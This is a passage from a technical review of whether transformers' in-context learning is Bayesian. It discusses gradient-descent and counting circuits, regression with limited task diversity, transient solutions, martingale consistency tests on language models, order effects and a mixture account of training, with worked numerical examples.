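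These one-layer networks weren't Bayes-optimal. Their prompts usually contained ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions, which is enough to determine the weights exactly, but a single linear layer can't compute the solution. The researchers could still identify the algorithm. Deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was less close with softmax attention.

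*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the first gradient step as gathering the context into a sufficient statistic and combining it with the query. That statistic is XᵀY, but the Bayesian prediction also depends on XᵀX. In one dimension, let S = Σx² and P = Σxy. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives P/(S + 1), while one gradient step gives η·P, with η fixed in the network's weights. If η is 0.2 and S and P are both 4, both methods give 0.8. If S and P are both 16, ridge regression gives 0.94 and the gradient step gives 3.2. The two agree only when S is close to the value for which training tuned the step size.

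Several gradient steps can imitate a prior that appears nowhere in the calculation. After t steps, the estimate is

w_t = (P/S)·[1 − (1 − η·S)^t].

With S = 4 and η = 0.1, the factor in square brackets is 0.40 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.78 after three. Ridge regression multiplies P/S by S/(S + 1), which is 0.80. A network that takes three steps would therefore shrink its estimate by almost exactly the amount the prior requires. But no component holds λ, because the shrinkage comes from the step size and the number of layers.

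### What later work found

Later research has found several algorithms for linear tasks, which vary with the architecture. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists versions of gradient descent that rescale the gradient or correct its bias, methods that resemble Newton's method, and ridge regression on features shared between tasks. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that computes the least-squares line directly. It calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". In one of the paper's runs, however, the trained network may not have carried out a division the way the construction does.

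A later paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), reports that gradient descent needs four steps to perform about as well as the closed formula. A two-layer transformer seems too small to take four steps by the known construction, which is evidence that it uses the closed formula instead. This isn't conclusive, because training might produce a more compact way to take the steps.

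For yes-or-no outputs, the usual model is logistic regression, whose posterior has no closed-form expression. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses an iterative method for this case. Such a method produces a single estimate of the weights, without a measure of their uncertainty.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes a circuit that comes closer to Bayes' rule. In its tasks, unknown mixture weights determine how much each of several past tokens influences the next one. A hand-built three-layer transformer takes one step of mirror descent on these weights, and the paper proves that the result is a first-order approximation to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Trained networks closely matched the construction in their predictions and attention patterns. In its most common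 form, a mirror-descent step multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and rescales the weights to sum to one, as Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods and rescales. But the weights here are the task's unknown parameters, so a posterior would be a distribution over all possible sets of weights, and the step produces only one set.

### Whether counting is a way of computing the posterior

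The counting circuit is the strongest candidate for being Bayesian, because the Dirichlet prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior and the data only change its parameters. For the symbols that follow A, the four observations change the parameters from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 4 and 2. Adding one to a count for each observation is exactly what Bayes' rule requires. A statistician who did this on paper would have computed the posterior, even without writing down an integral. If a network had to list a probability for every possible transition table to qualify as Bayesian, much of ordinary Bayesian statistics wouldn't qualify either.

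Feder and Urbanke split the Bayesian prediction into a set of sufficient statistics S, which for coin flips are the counts of heads and tails, and a map F from S to a prediction. Only F depends on the prior. They propose that attention collects S and the MLP layers learn F. After three heads and a tail, a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.67, while a prior split equally between biases of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.76. Finding the counts inside a network therefore doesn't show which posterior the network has computed, if any.

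D'Angelo and colleagues relate the circuit to the smoothing methods of older language models, which engineers used to avoid giving unseen words a probability of zero. Someone who added one to every count for that reason would build the same circuit without using Bayesian statistics. If any predictor that uses counts qualifies as Bayesian, calling a predictor Bayesian reveals very little about how it works.

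Much of this disagreement is about what "compute" means. The circuit with a start marker, like the counter machine, satisfies the representational claim but not the algorithmic one, under the definitions used for the coin machines. A more useful question is whether the network has a separate part that acts as its prior.

Editing the start marker can test this. Doubling its weight from three times that of a match to six times should add two to each count instead of one. For the counts 0, 3 and 1, the predictions should change from 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The same edit should give the right predictions for every other set of counts. Changing the marker's value vector should alter which symbols the prior makes more likely, but not the prior's weight relative to the evidence. In a network that approximates the prior through partial matches or a fixed number of gradient steps, no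 single edit should give the right predictions in all contexts.

Success would show that the network stores its prior separately and correctly combines it with the evidence. Like success on the transfer test, it wouldn't show that the network averages over tasks.

It is easier to test whether a network averages over hypotheses when no simple formula already gives the averaged prediction. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies networks trained on Markov chains of different orders, meaning that the next symbol depends on more previous symbols in some sequences than in others. An ideal predictor must weight each possible order by its posterior probability. The paper proves that, for first-order chains, two attention layers can compute how frequently each symbol follows any given symbol, and later layers could use these frequencies to calculate the likelihoods. The proof doesn't show that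 trained transformers do it this way.

Feder and Urbanke tested harder cases of this kind. In one, the followers of every symbol share an unknown overall tendency. When a symbol appears for the first time, an induction head has no earlier copy to match, but a Bayesian predictor can still use what followed other symbols. In one setting, an eight-layer transformer saved 0.793 bits compared with a uniform prediction, and the exact Bayesian predictor saved 0.799. In a setting where the overall frequencies of the symbols were a poor guide, a predictor that used only those frequencies did 0.211 bits worse than the Bayesian one, while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse. These networks must therefore do more than count the followers of the current symbol.

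In another task, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair of values, and the network has to work out which symbols share a value. There are 259,459,200 ways to assign the pairs, and the exact predictor averages over all of them. Eight-layer networks are too small to list them all, but they came within about 0.002 bits of the exact predictor after 1,024 symbols. After 256 symbols, when several assignments are still plausible, the difference was more than 0.02 bits. Averaging matters most at that stage, which suggests that the networks use an approximation that works best once the answer is nearly certain. Feder and Urbanke present their account of the mechanism as a hypothesis and warn that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

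A simpler mixture would allow a direct test. Suppose half the training sequences are flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and in the other half each flip depends on the one before, with uniform priors in both cases. After eight flips that alternate from heads to tails, the posterior probability that each flip depends on the one before is 0.94. The probability that the next flip is heads is 0.8 under that hypothesis and 0.5 under the ordinary coin, so the posterior predictive is 0.78. If a network averages the two predictions, some activation should encode the 0.94 weight. Setting that weight to one half should lower the prediction to 0.65 while the counts of heads, tails and transitions stay the same.

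## Tests on unfamiliar prompts and of Bayesian consistency

Training doesn't constrain a network's output in contexts that never occur in training, so circuits that agree on the training data can differ elsewhere, as the counter and table machines did at the eleventh flip. Researchers have therefore tested regression transformers on new tasks and new kinds of input. They have also checked whether a language model's predictions for different prompts are consistent with one another, as a single Bayesian reasoner's would be. A failure can be evidence against the algorithmic or representational claim, but often it is evidence only against the prior the researchers assumed.

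### Regression with a limited set of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M vectors of eight regression weights from a standard Gaussian. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, with fresh inputs and noise, and contained up to 16 examples. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million such sequences.

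They compared it with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a uniform prior over the M training vectors. It averages them, giving each vector w a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − w·x)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. The other predictor is ridge regression, which has the Gaussian prior from which the vectors came. The memorising predictor is optimal on the training tasks and ridge regression is optimal on new ones.

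Suppose there is only one weight, and the training tasks have weights of −1 and 1. A new task has a weight of 0.5, every input is 1, and the outputs average exactly 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.25, as in the experiment, the two predictors estimate the weight as follows.

| Predictor | After 1 example | After 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.40 | 0.49 |

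More examples only make the memorising predictor surer of a wrong answer.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, although this left its training loss higher than it could have been. Raventós and colleagues then varied the number of sequences per task. Extra training made the transformer less like ridge regression below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks and more like it above that threshold, even though, with 32,768 tasks, it had already been trained on each one almost 4,000 times.

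One test of whether the network was still memorising, only imprecisely, replaced each training vector in the memorising predictor with a Gaussian cloud, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed predictor. On tasks midway between two training tasks, a transformer trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression.

The word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to the prior over training tasks. Since ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a different prior, the result counts against one choice of prior and leaves the representational and algorithmic claims open. It does make one algorithm very unlikely above the threshold, namely averaging over M stored tasks. (Yan and colleagues later found that transformers rely on largely separate activation directions for new tasks.)

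The result also shows that the training data alone don't determine the prior, so knowing the task distribution isn't enough to predict which Bayesian predictor will fit. A four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it.

### Solutions that appear and fade

The prior that fits best can also change during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked two-layer transformers as they trained on the same kind of regression. With up to 128 training tasks, the finished networks resembled the memorising predictor, and with 362 or more they resembled ridge regression. But networks with 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their error on new tasks fell and later rose, although the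 training distribution stayed the same.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics. After n samples, a solution's score is roughly

n × loss + λ × ln n,

where λ measures its complexity and a lower score is better. Suppose the memorising solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a λ that is 20 higher. Ridge regression then scores better until n is about 20,000. They estimated λ for the finished networks and found that it rose with the number of tasks, overtaking the value for ridge regression at about the point where the transient appeared.

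The explanation is incomplete because it implies that ridge regression should always eventually be replaced, but above the threshold it never was. Gradient training is also not Bayesian inference over weights, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

Transience is again relevant only to the choice of prior. For circuit analysis, it is mainly a reason for caution, because a circuit found at one checkpoint may be gone at a later one. It could also help locate the prior, since the components that change when a network moves from one predictor to the other are good candidates for encoding it.

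### Inputs from unfamiliar directions

New tasks with familiar inputs are a fairly mild test. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a transformer on noiseless 20-dimensional regression, with all inputs drawn from a random 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested it on inputs from the perpendicular subspace. Least squares works equally well in both subspaces. The transformer did well in the training subspace, but its error rose sharply outside it.

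Hill and colleagues tested the transformer on inputs that mixed the familiar and unfamiliar subspaces in different proportions, and its errors didn't match those of least squares on the familiar part. So the network doesn't seem to be simply doing least squares and ignoring unfamiliar directions. That behavior would have roughly fit a Bayesian description, with a prior that those directions have no effect on the output.

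This is good evidence that the network as a whole does not run least squares on arbitrary inputs, but it is weaker evidence about the circuit after the first layer. Under plain gradient descent, the matrix that reads inputs into the residual stream changes only along directions present in the training inputs. Its response to the other ten directions stays random, so a working regression circuit could be receiving scrambled inputs. Retraining only that matrix on the new directions would show whether the rest of the network can solve the problem.

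Hill and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with unrestricted inputs but task weights from a 10-dimensional subspace, and reported very similar results. Bayes' rule predicts failure on tasks perpendicular to that subspace, because a prior learned from the training tasks gives the new ones no probability and the posterior mean can never leave the subspace. Failure with restricted tasks is therefore evidence only against a broad prior, whereas failure with restricted inputs is evidence against a general least-squares algorithm.

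They also found that, once there were enough examples to determine the weights, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's, even on familiar inputs. This is less damaging than it sounds, because without noise the error of least squares is then zero apart from rounding, and any approximation would be orders of magnitude worse.

Results about algorithms may not generalise across architectures, and *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether findings from simplified models hold for standard transformers. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), for example, the network that seemed to use the closed formula had linear attention and was trained to output the least-squares estimate, with a penalty favouring sparse weights.

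### The martingale property

Tests with a reference predictor depend on the choice of prior. A consistency test avoids this by comparing a model's predictions with one another.

Take the coin that has landed heads three times and tails once. With a uniform prior, the next flip is heads with probability 2/3. What about the flip after that? If the next flip is heads, the probability becomes 5/7, and if it is tails, 4/7. The average is

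2/3 · 5/7 + 1/3 · 4/7 = 2/3,

the same as before. Imagining a flip adds no information, so on average it must not change the forecast. This is the martingale property. A predictor that gave 0.8 instead of 5/7 after another head would break it, because its forecast for the second flip would be 0.72.

The martingale property holds for any Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. Bruno de Finetti proved that predictions for an infinite exchangeable sequence are always the posterior predictive for some prior. If a model violates the property, no prior over coin biases can explain its predictions.

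Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to models that are now old, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For example, they gave a model 50 coin flips, had it generate many continuations, and measured whether the proportion of heads drifted. They used a Bayesian reference model to estimate how much drift to expect by chance.

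Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 generated flips, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations were more common over 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property with numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Both models tested on a verbal version about symptoms and a disease also deviated.

Long continuations are a harsh test because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a model with a small probability of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step will accumulate departures. If that probability is 1%, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The short continuations are therefore more informative, and the coin results on them were mostly favourable to the Bayesian description.

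Continuations can also show how wide a model's posterior is, which a single prediction can't. If the posterior over the coin's bias is wide, the proportion of heads should vary between continuations, and this spread should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the expected rate. A model whose spread doesn't shrink as expected is a poor candidate for the representational claim, even if its average prediction is accurate.

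The results of Falck and colleagues count against the algorithmic claim if the latent tasks are fixed coins or fixed Gaussians, but they don't exclude updating over a richer set of tasks. This is narrower than their conclusion that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The ideal predictor for a mixture of ordinary coins and sequences in which each flip depends on the one before would also fail the test. After eight alternating flips that start with heads and end with tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.78 on the next flip but only 0.28 on the one after. Order matters in nearly all text, so allowing for this kind of dependence should help a language model predict it.

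### What order effects cost

Exchangeability also implies that shuffling the examples should not change the next prediction, but in language models it often does. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this dependence on position a clear violation of exchangeability, and tries to make generation less sensitive to order before applying Bayesian methods to it.

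Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that they cost little. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q the model's prediction for one ordering, and q̄ its average over orderings. Then

average of D(b ‖ q) = D(b ‖ q̄) + J,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and J, which is never negative, is the price of using a single ordering. Suppose the right answer is 2/3 and two orderings give 0.60 and 0.73. The average is right, so the whole loss is due to order, and it comes to only 0.015 bits.

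With 256 coin flips in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, after the researchers mixed in 1% of a uniform guess. Averaging over orderings of the flips reduced the difference to about 0.002 bits, which suggests that order caused most of the error. Averaging had a larger effect on questions that came with an unordered set of evidence, where it reduced the loss of an instruction-tuned model from the same family by 0.104 nats per token.

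This defends the Bayesian description of the outputs but not the algorithmic claim, because a measure that is barely sensitive to order effects also reveals little about the mechanism behind them. Chlon and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments don't show literal posterior distributions inside the network.

With four symbols and only four examples, Qwen was much closer to the Bayesian predictor than to a rule that predicts from raw frequencies, by 0.76 bits. But the Bayesian predictor adds 1/2 to each count, and Qwen was about equally close to a rule that adds 1. The comparison therefore shows that Qwen smooths its counts, but not which prior it uses.

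Their interventions are more informative about the circuit. When they renumbered the token positions so that every example had the same position, the variance across orderings fell by a factor of 21, and the loss rose by 0.020 nats. Much of the order effect therefore comes from positional information, not from how the model weighs evidence. They also exchanged a small set of activation directions between prompts with different counts, which moved the difference in output scores 85–88% of the way to its new value. Exchanging random directions had almost no effect. This supports the claim that the model represents the counts, though the exchange was in layers 24 and 26 of a 28-layer model, where the directions might already encode the coming prediction.

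Order effects can have a Bayesian explanation too. An observer who suspects that a coin's bias drifts over time should give recent flips more weight. So a simple recency effect may be evidence only against a prior in which the bias is constant.

### Averaging, selecting and updating

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, questioned the part of the algorithmic claim that says the network averages over hypotheses. They gave GPT-3.5 a sequence of coin flips that repeated a short pattern and asked whether the sequence was random. As the sequence grew longer, the answer switched sharply from "random" to "non-random". They argued that averaging would produce a gradual change, so they interpreted the sharp switch as model selection, where the network acts on the single most probable hypothesis.

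Averaging can also produce a fairly sharp change. A fair coin gives each flip a probability of 1/2, while the repeating pattern predicts it with certainty, so each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in the pattern's favour. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, the pattern's probability is 11% after seven flips and 89% after thirteen. An S-shaped curve is evidence for selection only if it is steeper than this. A steeper curve would count against averaging, but the network could still represent the whole posterior and act on the most probable hypothesis.

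In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested whether language models update by Bayes' rule, using a method that distinguishes a bad prior from a bad update. They asked language models to imitate a linear model on random inputs, first without data, and fitted a line to the answers. Repeating this with 100 phrasings of the task gave a distribution of lines, which they treated as the language model's prior. They did the same with data in the prompt to get its posterior, then applied Bayes' rule to the extracted prior and compared the result with the extracted posterior.

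The two did not consistently agree on real datasets. Since the test uses the model's own prior, the researchers' choice of prior can't explain the mismatches. The mismatches count against the algorithmic claim for these tasks if the extraction works. That is uncertain, because variation between phrasings may not reflect the model's uncertainty, and the model may not have followed the instruction to be linear.

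### A Bayesian account of training

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* gives the most complete reply to these objections, at least to those that concern the prior. It treats a network's prediction as a mixture,

p·M + (1 − p)·G,

where M is the memorising predictor and G is the generalising one, such as ridge regression. The weight p is the posterior probability of M given the training data. After N training steps,

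log [p / (1 − p)] = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − C.

ΔL is the amount by which M's loss on the training tasks is lower than G's, and C measures how much more complex M is than G. To estimate C, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs, raised each size to the power β, and took the difference. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later the loss term can overtake it, and the network memorises. With more tasks, M needs more stored data and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the change comes later. One formula thus covers both task diversity and transience. It puts the crossover at

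N* = [C / (γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, halving ΔL multiplies N* by four, and halving ΔL while doubling C multiplies it by sixteen. If ΔL is tiny, the crossover may lie beyond any practical training run. That would explain why Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above which networks moved only towards ridge regression. In a simpler setting, drawing balls from urns, the 2025 paper found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Because the settings differ, it isn't clear whether the threshold is a real boundary or only reflects a very long delay.

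A close fit to a Bayesian formula is weak evidence by itself. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas to how small transformers improve with more examples. The table gives the normalised error from fitting the whole curve, and from fitting the first 5% and predicting the rest.

| Formula | Whole curve | Predicting the rest |
|---|---|---|
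| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

All four describe the data about equally well, and the Bayesian formula stands out only in prediction.

The mixture account does well by that standard, and several results could have refuted it. The networks' predictions could have been far from any mixture of M and G. The time to transience could have grown in proportion to the number of tasks, or more slowly, but it grew faster, as the formula implies. Network size was a weaker test. Wider networks memorised more, which the account attributes to a smaller β, but β was a fitted parameter and could just as easily have risen.

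The paper's broader conclusion is that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This is much harder to refute, because memorising, generalising and mixing the two all count as Bayesian under some assumptions. The consistency tests matter because only a failure that no prior could explain would count against this conclusion.

The account also constrains circuits less than its success suggests, because p depends on the training run and not on the prompt. In the earlier case of tasks −1 and 1, suppose that p is one half. After 16 examples of the new task, M estimates the weight as 1.00 and G estimates it as 0.49, so the formula gives 0.75. A Bayesian who was initially undecided between an old task and a new one would by then be almost certain that the task was new, and would answer 0.49. The posterior in the formula describes what training has selected, and the formula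 doesn't require the network to compute that posterior while reading a prompt.

A fixed mixture violates the martingale property. Suppose M has a prior split equally between coin biases of 0.1 and 0.9, G has a uniform prior, and the mixture weights their predictions equally. After one head, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.743 on the next flip and 0.738 on the one after. The difference is small, but it means no single prior over biases can produce these predictions, even though M and G are both exactly Bayesian.

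The researchers evaluated the account mainly on sequences from training tasks, so we don't know whether the weight stays fixed on new tasks. If the weight shifted with the evidence in the prompt, the network would be doing some of the updating itself. If it stayed fixed, the formula would fit equally well whether an intermediate network contained two circuits whose outputs add together or one circuit that computes the blend directly. Disabling components could distinguish these cases. If there are two circuits, removing one part should leave M's predictions, and removing another should leave G's.
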